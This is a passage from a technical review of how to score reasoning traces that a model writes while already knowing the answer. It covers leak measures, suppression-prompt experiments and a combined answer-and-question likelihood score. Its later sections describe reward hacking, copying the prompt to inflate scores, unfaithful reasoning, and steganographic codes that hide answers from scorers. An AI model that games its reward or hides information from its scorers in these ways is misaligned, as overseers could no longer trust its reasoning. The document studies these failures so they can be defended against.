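The sums run over the content words w of the answer that are absent from the question. n_z(w) and n_y(w) are the number of times w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. Suppose the answer adds "cool" and "dry", each with weight 2, and "cellar", with weight 4. A trace that contains "cool" and "cellar" scores 6/8, or 0.75. The same trace with "underground room" in place of "cellar" scores 0.25, although a reader learns just as much from it.

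Trajectory anchoring compares how uncertain a model is about the next token of the trace with and without the answer in view:

A_traj = average over positions t of [H(next token | x, z before t) − H(next token | x, y, z before t)]

H is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If there are four equally likely continuations without the answer and two with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and that position contributes 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues evaluate five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace.

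Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the model's initial surprise at the answer that the trace removes:

A_prob = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)], limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood per token, in base 2. If an answer scores −4 without the trace and −1 with it, the trace removes three quarters of the surprise, and A_prob is 0.75. The numerator is the likelihood lift per token, so for a single question this measure ranks traces in the same order as the answer term, apart from ties among traces that don't help at all. It also fails to distinguish a trace that derives the answer from one that copies it.

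Trajectory anchoring can miss leaks for a different reason. After "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so try", a model with only the question may confidently expect 7, while a model with the answer may confidently expect 83. Both predictions have low entropy, so the measure records almost nothing at the point where the trace leaks. It also uses only five positions per trace, so it may well skip that point altogether. Peng and colleagues also report the divergence between the two sets of predictions, which would register such a disagreement, and this divergence supports their main comparison.

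Wu and colleagues used the lexical and probabilistic measures alongside a search for giveaway phrases. They gave a model hints about its failed attempts at hard problems. In one version the model continued freely, and in another it could choose only tokens that would have been reasonably likely without the hint. The restriction cut giveaway phrases from 25.4 per attempt to 0.02. Among the problems that both versions solved, probabilistic anchoring fell only from 8.4% to 5.6%. Some of the remaining anchoring may reflect honest derivation, but the absence of giveaway phrases is poor evidence that a trace is independent of the hint.

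### Telling a model to ignore the answer

Peng and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell the model not to reveal the answer it has seen. They used requests that people had sent to chatbots on the comparison site LMArena, paired with polished replies from Qwen3-Max. A smaller Qwen model wrote traces leading to each reply under three different prompts. With the neutral prompt, it was asked only for the reasoning. With the suppression prompt, it was forbidden to give any hint of the solution. With a stronger version of that prompt, it was also told that an "Almighty Ruler" would severely punish leaks.

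In their alternative, the model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps with tags such as "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack". Each step names an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. It can see the answer at both stages, but the skeleton gives it something else to follow.

The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is the level of traces written without the answer and 50 is roughly typical of the four methods:

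| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Suppression with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Suppression slightly reduced the visible overlap and increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it, but they leave testing this to future work. The increase is also fragile. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the study used a different entropy measure, and when the researchers reran it against traces written without the answer, plain suppression no longer raised the score. They have since retired that measure, mainly because it described how uncertainty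 varies along a trace rather than how much the trace depends on the answer. It is safer to conclude that suppression doesn't help much than that it makes anchoring worse.

Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both rated the skeleton's traces on 500 examples as more self-contained and less dependent on the answer than those from the neutral prompt. Their ratings differed on suppression, which slightly increased dependence according to Claude and slightly reduced it according to GPT-5.4.

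Peng and colleagues then trained models on 100,000 such traces from a much larger Qwen model. In a further variant, they first fine-tuned the larger model to write skeletons reliably. The scores for Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), long conversations (MultiChallenge) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025) were:

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
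| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The model had scored 70.0 on AIME before this training, so even the best traces lowered its score substantially. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data.

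When Tang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, the ranking of the remedies changed. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 21.7% over six benchmarks after training on suppressed traces, 19.5% when the prompt included the threat, and 7.7% with skeletons. Verified traces written without the answer gave 27.2%. The skeleton came last for all six models trained, which they attribute to its origin in general instruction-following. When Kimi-K3 wrote the suppressed traces instead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average fell to 7.4%. Kimi-K3 tended to mention the answer early and to refer to the instruction that forbade this.

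No prompt in these experiments reliably produces traces free of leaks. Even with the skeleton, Peng and colleagues classed only 54.8% of traces as low in both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, compared with 38.0% under the neutral prompt, so a developer who generates several rationalisations of one answer would still have to choose among them.

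## Adding the question: the combined score

A trace that only repeats the answer gives little idea of what the question was. A developer can exploit this weakness by scoring each trace on how well it predicts the question as well as the answer:

S(z) = log p_trained(y | x, z) + λ · log p_reference(x | z)

The first part is the answer term, computed as before by the model in training. The second part is the question term, the log-likelihood that the frozen reference model assigns to the question given the trace. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the question term counts relative to the answer term. Neither log-likelihood can exceed zero, so a trace scores well only if it predicts both the question and the answer. The question term heavily penalizes traces that could belong to almost any question.

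The combined score adds two familiar kinds of reward, one for predicting a known answer and one for reconstructing an input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats these as neighbouring families of methods.

### What Bayes' rule supports

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the trace as a hidden variable that links a question to its answer. From that viewpoint, the natural quantity to look for is p(z | x, y), the probability of a trace given both. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of the three texts:

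p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | x, z)

Dividing by p(x, y) gives p(z | x, y), and in logarithms this is Bayes' rule:

log p(z | x, y) = log p(y | x, z) + log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log p(x, y)

The last term is the same for every trace written for one question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With λ = 1, the combined score keeps the first two terms and drops log p(z), the log-likelihood of the trace on its own. By the chain rule, the two remaining terms add up to log p(x, y | z). The score therefore favours the trace that best predicts the question and answer together, regardless of how likely the trace itself is.

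One practical reason to drop log p(z) is that it falls with every token. At an average of −1 per token, a 300-token trace would score 200 points lower than a 100-token trace, and that difference would outweigh the answer term. The candidates also come from a language model, so most are already fluent. If the term stayed, it would combine with the question term to form the trace likelihood log p(z | x), an alternative penalty that doesn't require predicting the question. The drawback of dropping log p(z) is that nothing in the score penalizes a trace that copies both the question and the answer.

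The derivation assumes that all the terms come from one probability distribution. The combined score takes them from two models, so it is a heuristic and not the true posterior probability of the trace under either model. Older two-directional scores had the same problem. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) notes that its forward and backward probabilities come from separately trained models. Using one model wouldn't fully solve this, because a language model's predictions of a question from a trace may be inconsistent with its predictions of a trace from the question. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) have to assume that the two are consistent to prove anything about their reverse score.

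The posterior also differs from the distribution that developers' candidates come from. If a single model supplied every term, p(z | x, y) would describe traces that the model might have written from the question alone, reweighted by how well they lead to the answer. Developers, however, obtain candidates from a model with the answer in its prompt, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a model's traces justify a known answer rather than search for one.

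### Why a bare answer predicts the question badly

Many questions have the same answer. For example, £12 is the price of four £3 tickets, a quarter of £48, and the change from £20 after spending £8. If a trace contained only the answer, £12, and left 1,000 questions equally plausible, the reference model could give each of them a probability of at most 0.001, a log-likelihood of −6.9. A derivation rules out nearly all of those questions because it includes particular quantities and the relations between them. This argument is weaker when the answer is long and distinctive, since a complete proof may well identify the theorem.

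Bayes' rule also shows what the question term ignores:

log p(x | z) − log p(x) = log p(z | x) − log p(z)

The right-hand side compares how likely the trace is for this question with how likely it is over all questions. An opening such as "Let's work through this carefully" is about equally likely for every question, so it gains nothing. "The answer is £12" gains a little because it fits only questions with that answer, but it gains about as much for each of those questions. A trace about 18 pencils in groups of three fits very few questions, so it gains more.

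The term log p(x) on the left-hand side is the likelihood of the question without any trace. Like the likelihood of the answer without a trace, it is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change their ranking. Subtracting it helps when comparing traces across questions, because a question full of rare names has a low likelihood whatever the trace contains.

Developers of chatbots had a similar problem with replies that fit everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles, and for the message "How old are you?" it gave "I don't know" a score of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" a score of −1.64. They wanted to penalise replies that are likely regardless of the message, so they subtracted λ log p(T), where T is the reply, from the usual log p(T | S), where S is the message.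 Bayes' rule turns this into

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

after they drop a term in log p(S), which is constant for a given message just as log p(x) is for a given question. The forward part differs from the answer term, because it scores the candidate reply itself and not a known answer that follows it. The backward part has the same form as the question term.

Li and colleagues trained on 23 million Twitter exchanges, generated a long list of candidate replies for each message, and reranked it with this formula. Overlap with human replies, measured by the BLEU score, rose from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words generated rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The test set favoured this approach somewhat, because the conversations were chosen partly for being interesting. They point out that reranking can only find a good reply if the list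 contains one. The same limit applies to rationalisations.

Qiu and colleagues use the backward direction alone. They studied agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel and don't have to write from left to right. These agents tended to repeat an action that had just failed, apparently because its text was still in their context. Suppose the context multiplies the probability of an action by some factor that is the same for every task. The probability of task u given action a is

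p(u | a) = p(u) p(a | u) / Σ p(u′) p(a | u′)

where the sum runs over all tasks u′. The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels, apart from a reweighting of the tasks that is the same for all actions. Qiu and colleagues sampled 20 candidate actions at each step and chose among them by the likelihood of the task. The average success rate was higher than that of agents that took the first valid action in 13 of 16 comparisons. On household tasks, one model went from 8.7% to 16.2%. The result carries over to traces only by analogy, but it supports the idea that a reverse score discounts text that is likely for reasons unrelated to the question.

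### Three traces about pencils

Take the question "Pencils cost 3 for £2. What do 18 cost?" The answer is £12. Suppose a model that knows this writes three candidate traces:

- Derivation: "18 pencils make 6 groups of 3. Each group costs £2, so the total is 6 times £2."
- Bare answer: "The total is clearly £12."
- Restatement: "The shop sells pencils in threes for £2, and we need the price of 18."

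The following log-likelihoods per token are invented for illustration:

| Trace | Answer term | Question term |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Bare answer | −0.02 | −3.0 |
| Restatement | −2.0 | −0.4 |

A value of −0.02 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.98 per token, and −3.0 to one of 0.05. The bare answer all but settles the answer and barely helps with the question. The restatement does the reverse. The derivation comes second on both measures, and its combined score depends on λ:

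| λ | Derivation | Bare answer | Restatement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −2.00 | Bare answer |
| 0.05 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −2.02 | Bare answer |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.52 | −2.20 | Derivation |
| 1 | −1.30 | −3.02 | −2.40 | Derivation |
| 3 | −3.50 | −9.02 | −3.20 | Restatement |

The derivation has the highest combined score when λ is between about 0.095 and 2.57. It scores higher than the bare answer when −0.2 − 1.1λ > −0.02 − 3.0λ, which requires λ > 0.18/1.9. It scores higher than the restatement when −0.2 − 1.1λ > −2.0 − 0.4λ, which requires λ < 1.8/0.7.

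If the question scores −3.2 per token without any trace, subtracting this baseline at λ = 1 raises each of the three scores by 3.2, to 1.90, 0.18 and 0.80. The derivation still has the highest score.

A wide range of λ works here because the derivation scores nearly as well as the bare answer on the answer term, which might not happen on a harder problem. If a terse derivation scored −1.2 on the answer and −2.0 on the question, with the other two traces unchanged, it would need λ above 1.18 to beat the bare answer and below 0.5 to beat the restatement, so no weight would select it. A weighted sum can pick a trace that is second best on both terms only if it is close enough to the best on each.

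Length normalisation changes how much weight a given λ puts on the question. Suppose the answer has 2 tokens and the question 12. With total log-likelihoods instead of averages, the derivation scores −0.4 on the answer and −13.2 on the question, and the restatement scores −4.0 and −4.8. At λ = 1, the weight in Bayes' rule, the restatement wins with −8.8 against −13.6. It does predict the pair better, because most of the pair's text is the question. With totals, the derivation beats the other two traces only for λ between about 0.016 and 0.43. For a single question, switching between totals and averages only rescales λ. Across a dataset, however, a fixed λ with totals would weigh the question far more heavily in long word problems than in short ones, so averages are the safer choice.

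Once the score drops log p(z) and takes its terms from two models, the theory no longer determines λ, so a developer has to find it by trial. Li and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a separate set of conversations. For traces, a developer could label a few hundred candidates by hand as derivations, leaks or restatements and keep the λ that most often ranks a derivation first.

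### Why the reference model stays frozen

Besides keeping the scores stable, freezing the reference model guards against private codes. If developers trained it together with the model that writes the traces and rewarded both for recovering the question, the two could develop a code in which, for example, an odd phrase indicates a question about pencils. The question term would then rise even though the trace explained no more to anyone else.

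Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this happening between two image networks, one that turned aerial photographs into maps and one that turned the maps back into photographs. Training adjusted both networks so that the restored photograph would match the original. The restored photographs contained details that the maps didn't visibly show, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that appeared on the map as solid grey. The first network had hidden these details in a faint, fine-grained signal. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the restoration, as did ordinary JPEG compression. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph, which Chu and colleagues read as a sign that it was adapting to the code.

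Freezing the second model stops this mutual adaptation, but the model can still be fooled. Chu and colleagues also kept the second network fixed and adjusted only the map, step by step, to bring the output closer to a target. They could make almost any map produce whatever photograph they wanted, with changes to the map too small to see. A writer trained for long enough against a frozen reference model might likewise find phrases that raise the question term for no good reason. Picking the best of 16 finished traces applies much less optimization pressure, because the traces were not adjusted to suit the reference model.

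Joint training doesn't always end in a code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activations in words, and a further model to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions stayed readable even though nothing in the objective required it, which they credit to a suitable starting point and a penalty on drifting away from it. The share of variance that the reconstruction captured rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. Some descriptions contained false details, though usually on the right theme. Penalizing drift from a frozen reference model is therefore an easy precaution, though perhaps not the only one that would work.

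It also uses a second model to score the trace. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* argues that rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to reason in a way that others can follow, and cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began to mix languages in its traces. The answer term has the same limitation because it depends only on the trained model. An early snapshot of the trained model, used as the reference model, will share most of its quirks, so a model from another family would be a stricter test. Its tokeniser could be different, because the reference model's scores are compared only with one another.

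### Selecting a trace, step by step

1. Put the question and its answer in a prompt and sample K traces, for example 16.
2. Discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Cut the closing statement of the answer from the others.
3. Run the trained model once over the question, the trace and the known answer, and average the log probabilities of the answer's tokens.
4. Run the reference model once over a fixed instruction, the same trace and the question, and average the log probabilities of the question's tokens.
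5. Add the first average to λ times the second, and take the trace with the highest total.
6. Reject it if the trained model predicts the answer no better with the trace than without it.
7. Restore the closing answer, remove the hint from the prompt, and add the example to the training set.

The fourth step needs an instruction because an ordinary language model predicts a text only from what comes before it, so the trace has to come first, with some indication that a question will follow. The sixth step is the requirement that Patnaik and colleagues used in COALITION.

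After a round of training, only the answer terms of old traces need recomputing, but it is better to sample new traces too. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* reports that taking many training steps on the same traces, as STaR does, led the model to memorise them.

Scoring a trace takes little time because it needs only one pass of each model. For a question of 40 tokens, an answer of 5, and 16 traces of 800 tokens each, writing the traces means generating 12,800 tokens, one after another within each trace. Scoring them takes 32 passes, and the two models read about 27,000 tokens in total, not counting the instruction. If the models are the same size, that is roughly twice the arithmetic of writing the traces, but each pass handles all its tokens in parallel. The developer can't reuse the computation from the writing stage, because the prompt there contained the answer.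 Both models also have to fit in memory, although many reinforcement learning pipelines keep a reference model loaded anyway.

### Evidence from methods that predict the input

The most direct test of whether predicting the input helps to rank outputs comes from Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*. A time-reversed language model, in their usage, scores a query given a response. They built some by training on text with the tokens in reverse order, so that the model learned to predict what came before. Another was an ordinary model with a prompt such as "Generate a question that would result in the following answer". Gemini-Pro-1.0 wrote 16 responses to each of 805 varied requests, and each method chose one. GPT-4 then compared the chosen response with one of its own. The win rates, corrected for GPT-4's preference for long responses,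 were:

| How the response was chosen | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single response, no choice | 24.4 |
| Likelihood of response given query, ordinary model | 24.3 |
| Likelihood of response given query, Gemini itself | 27.1 |
| Likelihood of query given response, ordinary model | 29.2 |
| Likelihood of query given response, reversed model | 32.4 |

The two ordinary models had the same kind of training, so the gap of about five points between them comes mainly from the direction of scoring. The question term corresponds to the 29.2% row. A reversed model might improve that term further, but a developer would have to train one from scratch.

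Yerram and colleagues also show that rewarding a model for backward likelihood changes it in a way that no change of sampling temperature can reproduce. In their analysis, the model is adjusted to maximise a reward while staying close to its original behaviour. If the reward is the model's own likelihood for the response, the result is equivalent to sampling from the original model at a lower temperature. If the reward is the backward likelihood, the new probability of a response A to a query Q is proportional to p(A | Q) · p(Q | A)^α, where α depends on how far the model may depart from its original behaviour.

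Yerram and colleagues also tested how well models could find the sentence in a news article that supported a line of its summary. Predicting the summary from the article worked far better than predicting the article from the summary. They conclude that it is easier to predict the text with less information from the text with more. The question term usually works in this easier direction, predicting a short question from a long trace. Their experiments show that predicting the query helps to find good responses, but they don't test whether it exposes leaks, because none of the models that wrote the responses had seen a correct answer.

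*CCQA* (2025) applies the same idea to small models without using likelihoods. The model writes several solutions. If no answer has a clear majority, it generates a question from each solution and keeps the solution whose question most resembles the original.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward closest to the question term's exact form. They train chemistry models on paired tasks, such as describing a molecule in words and recovering the molecule from the description. The reward for an output is the average per-token log-likelihood of the original input given that output, under a frozen copy of the model. They use likelihood partly because it takes a single pass, while generating the input again would take many. This training improved performance on the main tasks by up to 55%, although the reward never used a correct output.

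The obvious way to cheat is to return the input unchanged. Kong and colleagues prevent this with a second reward for outputs in the required format, weighted so heavily that no malformed output can score higher than a well-formed one. This works when a program can tell a molecule's formula from its description by format. A trace and its question are both ordinary prose, so a format check can't tell them apart. In a variant of the method, training alternates between the two tasks, and the latest model replaces the frozen copy at each switch. The scorer therefore stays fixed within a phase but can improve between phases.

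Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, use likelihood to choose among rationales, but their aim is to produce new problems. Their system starts from a set of concepts c, writes a rationale z that works out how to combine them, and then writes a problem x. To improve the rationales, they give a model the concepts together with an existing problem, so it works backwards from a known result as in rationalisation. It writes eight rationales, and they fine-tune it on the one with the highest value of

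log p(x | z, c) + log p(z | c)

They then train the model that writes problems on the improved rationales, and alternate between the two steps.

The reward's first term corresponds to the question term. The second is the likelihood of the rationale, which the combined score leaves out. Including it removes most of the benefit of copying the problem. Quoting the problem in full makes it easy to predict afterwards, but the quoted words lower the likelihood of the rationale. The reward has no counterpart to the answer term, since the problem is the text that the rationale has to explain.

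Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the resulting problems, using solutions from a stronger model. It scored 73.1% on AIME 2024 and 46.5% on HMMT, a harder student competition. Without the alternating steps, the scores were 69.8% and 41.3%, and the model's rating on Codeforces programming problems fell from 1815 to 1592. The model that scores the rationales is also trained here, so some of the improvement in likelihood may come from the two models adapting to each other. The comparison also removes all the alternating steps at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing rationales that predict the problem.

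## Cases that test the combined score

A fourth trace about the pencils defeats the combined score at any weight. It reads: "Pencils cost 3 for £2. What do 18 cost? The total is £12." Both models only have to repeat words they have just read, so the answer term might be −0.01 per token and the question term −0.1. With λ = 1, the copy compares with the original derivation and two further traces as follows (the values are again invented):

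| Trace | Answer term | Question term | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.30 |
| Question and answer copied | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| Question copied, then derivation | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| One-line assertion | −0.01 | −1.1 | −1.11 |

The copy scores higher than the derivation on both terms, so changing λ can't reverse the order. The one-line assertion, "At 3 for £2, 18 pencils come to £12", also outscores the derivation. It contains the same quantities but omits the working. The question term excludes bare answers but not every leak, because a trace can contain the question's details without using them.

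The third trace shows how restating the problem, an otherwise harmless habit, weakens the score. If every candidate opens this way, the question term is near zero for all of them. The ranking then depends only on the answer term, which favours the copy.

This habit of repeating the prompt is common. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) present FLIP, a method in which a small model reads a response and guesses the instruction behind it. The reward is the overlap in words between the guess and the real instruction. They found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, before any training with FLIP, reproduced the whole prompt in 5.3% of responses and part of it in 29.3%, and paraphrased it in 34.3%.

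FLIP is partly protected against responses that contain the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, the guessing model doesn't simply copy a prompt it finds in the response, and its guess still depends on the rest of the text. When they inserted a paraphrased instruction into bad responses, FLIP's accuracy fell but stayed above that of models asked to judge the responses directly. The question term lacks this protection because it measures the likelihood that the reference model assigns to the question's exact words.

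Cutting a trace's closing answer helps a little. If the copied trace states £12 only in its last line, the cut leaves just a restatement, which scores lower than the derivation at λ = 1. But the cut doesn't remove £12 if it also appears earlier in the trace.

### Three possible repairs

A developer can delete copied text before scoring and keep the full trace for training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* when they measure whether reasoning is sufficient. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, with and without the question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times. Reasoning that quoted the question would pass trivially, so a stricter version also deletes paraphrases of the question. When they rewarded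 models for the looser measure, scores on the stricter one rose too, which suggests that the models had not merely learned to repeat the question.

Deletion removes all of the copied pencil trace. Its question term then falls to −3.2, the same value as with no trace, so the trace is rejected because it doesn't meet the requirement of helping to predict the answer.

It is hard to decide what to delete. String matching misses paraphrases, and judge models can miss answers too. Cheng and colleagues told their judge to flag only a complete answer in one continuous statement, so it would miss an answer scattered through the trace. *RORA* trains a small model to guess the label from the explanation alone, then flags the words that most influence its guesses across the dataset. The model is kept small so that it picks up shortcuts but can't follow reasoning. This approach needs many explanations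 that share a few labels, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open ones.

Deletion can also damage good traces. The pencil derivation needs the numbers 18, 3 and 2, which all come from the question. A strict rule would delete them, and the derivation would no longer make sense, but a rule that deletes only long runs of shared words would leave the one-line assertion untouched.

Another fix is to restore log p(z), the log-likelihood of the trace on its own, which the combined score drops from Bayes' rule. This penalizes quoting the question, as in the reward that Zhao and colleagues used. The question has 12 tokens at −3.2 each, so quoting it lowers log p(z) by 38.4. Quoting raises the question's total log-likelihood from −36 with the bare answer to −1.2, a gain of 34.8, which is less than the 38.4 lost.

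The restored term also penalises traces that include working. Suppose the derivation has 25 tokens with a log-probability of −1.6 each, and the bare answer has 7 at −1. With all three terms as totals, the derivation scores −0.4 − 13.2 − 40 = −53.6, and the bare answer scores −0.04 − 36 − 7 = −43.0. The bare answer again scores higher, although the question term was meant to exclude it. Averaging log p(z) over the trace's tokens would reduce the effect of length, but a writer can raise the average by adding predictable filler.

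Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, saw that happen in a related problem. They studied requests with an added constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. One model met that constraint by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and nothing else. By Bayes' rule, a good response y to a request x with constraint c should maximise

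log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The usual reward checks the constraint, which is the first term, and omits the second. Yoon and colleagues added the second term back as a bonus based on the response's average likelihood under a frozen reference model. The responses grew long and repetitive, and the share of adjacent token pairs that were distinct fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7%.

They then limited the bonus with two bounds. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it, and the likelihoods of these responses, given the request alone, become the lower and upper bounds. A response between the bounds earns the bonus if it satisfies at least part of the constraint. Below the lower bound it keeps only the reward for the constraint, and above the upper bound it gets nothing. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, with quality rated by GPT-5.6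 Sol, were:

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraint and unlimited likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Both bounds | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| Lower bound only | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Upper bound only | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |

Only the version with both bounds improved on the untrained model in both respects, but it lost much of the gain in constraints met.

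The same idea suggests limiting the question term. Rejecting every trace whose question term is above a ceiling, as in the method of Yoon and colleagues, works better than capping the term. A ceiling of −0.5 removes the copied trace. A cap that counts every value above −1.1 as −1.1 only lowers the copy's combined score from −0.11 to −1.11, which is still ahead of the derivation's −1.30 because the copy keeps its advantage on the answer.

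But the ceiling also removes the honest derivation that opens by restating the problem, and it still lets some partial copies through. With an answer term of −0.01, a leaking trace scores higher than the derivation whenever its question term is above −1.29. A ceiling below −1.1 would reject the derivation, so leaks with question terms between −1.29 and −1.1 get through at any setting that keeps it. The one-line assertion is one of these leaks, and catching it requires some check that the trace contains the steps between the question and the answer.

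### Sound derivations with low scores

The question term can also lower the score of good reasoning. An abstract solution might read, "The ratio of 18 to 3 is 6, and each unit is worth 2, so multiply 6 by 2." It might score −0.2 for predicting the answer, the same as the original derivation. But it doesn't mention pencils, prices or pounds, so the reference model has little basis for predicting those details of the question, and the question term might fall to −2.3. At λ = 1 the trace scores −2.50, below the −2.40 of the restatement, which didn't attempt to solve the problem. This ranking is wrong, and the error is worst for traces that teach the most general method.

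A developer could average the question term over only the numbers in the question. The reference model predicts each number with the question's preceding words in its context, so omitting the story from a trace lowers its score only slightly. This helps with arithmetic but not with questions whose content lies in the words, and it makes copying numbers raise the score even more.

Irrelevant facts cause a similar error. Suppose the pencil question has 48 further tokens about the shop's address, the colours on display and a ruler that somebody else bought. The derivation correctly leaves them out. If it predicts the 12 relevant tokens at −1.1 and the rest at −3.2, its question term is −2.78. A trace that mentions every detail before giving the same derivation might predict the extra tokens at −0.5, for an average of −0.62. The padded trace scores much higher, although its extra sentences add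 nothing to the derivation.

The extra facts also make the score less reliable at rejecting bare answers. The bare answer's question term is now −3.16, only 0.38 below the derivation's, compared with a gap of 1.9 for the short question. The derivation now scores higher than the bare answer only if λ is above 0.47, up from about 0.095. A developer who chose λ = 0.3 on short problems would therefore select the bare answer here. Scoring only the relevant facts would solve this, but somebody first has to identify them, which is often a large part of solving the problem.

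### Invalid arguments with the right answer

Another possible trace for the pencil problem is "There are 18 pencils, sold 3 for £2. Multiply 3 by 2 to get 6, and subtract this from 18." This gives the right answer, £12, but the method is nonsense, and for 30 pencils it would give £24 instead of £20. The trace includes every quantity and leads directly to the answer, so its terms might be −0.05 and −1.1. Its total would then be −1.15, which is higher than the sound derivation's score, because neither term depends on whether subtraction makes sense here. The answer term penalizes only mistakes that lead to a different number.

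Such cases also occur outside toy problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts in tests of advanced science, conjectures that training on final answers encourages these shortcuts. Such training rewards a correct answer whether the model derived it or found it by search, so guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up.

Evidence is mixed on whether predicting the question exposes faulty reasoning. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict text from back to front. When this model scored chains of reasoning by how well they predicted the question, correct chains consistently outscored hallucinated ones. An error can change which question a text seems to answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model infers a question about China from a response that names the panda as the animal symbolising the United States.

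FLIP was much weaker on mathematics. When 13 small models used it to pick the best of four responses, they were right 59.6% of the time on a test of staying on topic, but only 27.2% on mathematics, where chance is 25%. The methods may explain some of the difference between these findings, since *LEDOM* measures likelihood and FLIP compares words. The kind of error probably matters too, because a hallucinated fact can suggest a different question, while the subtraction above uses only numbers from the original one.

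A separate check of the steps might catch more. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected cases in which models reached a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem through an unacknowledged illogical step. They counted a case only if the model labelled the step illogical when asked in a separate run. So a model can sometimes recognise a fault in its own reasoning, but this design can't show how often it would miss one.

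### Answers hidden in wording or punctuation

A careful reader can see the leaks described so far, but a trace can also carry the answer in a form that looks harmless. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) showed this for an older kind of explanation, a rationale made of words selected from a text. A generator network selects the words, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. Training rewards both networks when the predictor is right.

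The generator can satisfy this reward without explaining anything. For example, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the predictor could learn to tell the two apart by position, whatever the words mean. The paper calls this degeneration and reports signs of it in beer reviews. An earlier method tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", apparently using some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. This signalling worked poorly on new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that used the whole text.

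Showing the generator a predicted label made the problem worse, which is relevant to rationalisations because their writers also see the answer. In one experiment, where the generator could select about 10% of each review, giving it the label raised the predictor's accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked from 86.1% to 68.4%. Ranking the explanations by prediction accuracy alone would therefore have favoured those that agreed less with the human annotations.

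The remedy was a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left out. The generator is trained to make this network fail, so it can't leave out the real evidence and send a code instead. With this addition, the share of words that matched the annotations recovered to 85.7%, and accuracy stayed at 86.2%.

A code of this kind would raise the answer term of the combined score and leave the question term almost unchanged. Suppose a trace for a multiple-choice question uses a semicolon in its first sentence when the answer is B. The semicolon has no value until the trained model learns what it means, so it would hardly affect the ranking in the first round of selection. It could gain value over several rounds if the trained model also writes the traces. Freezing the reference model doesn't prevent this, because the code acts on the answer term instead.

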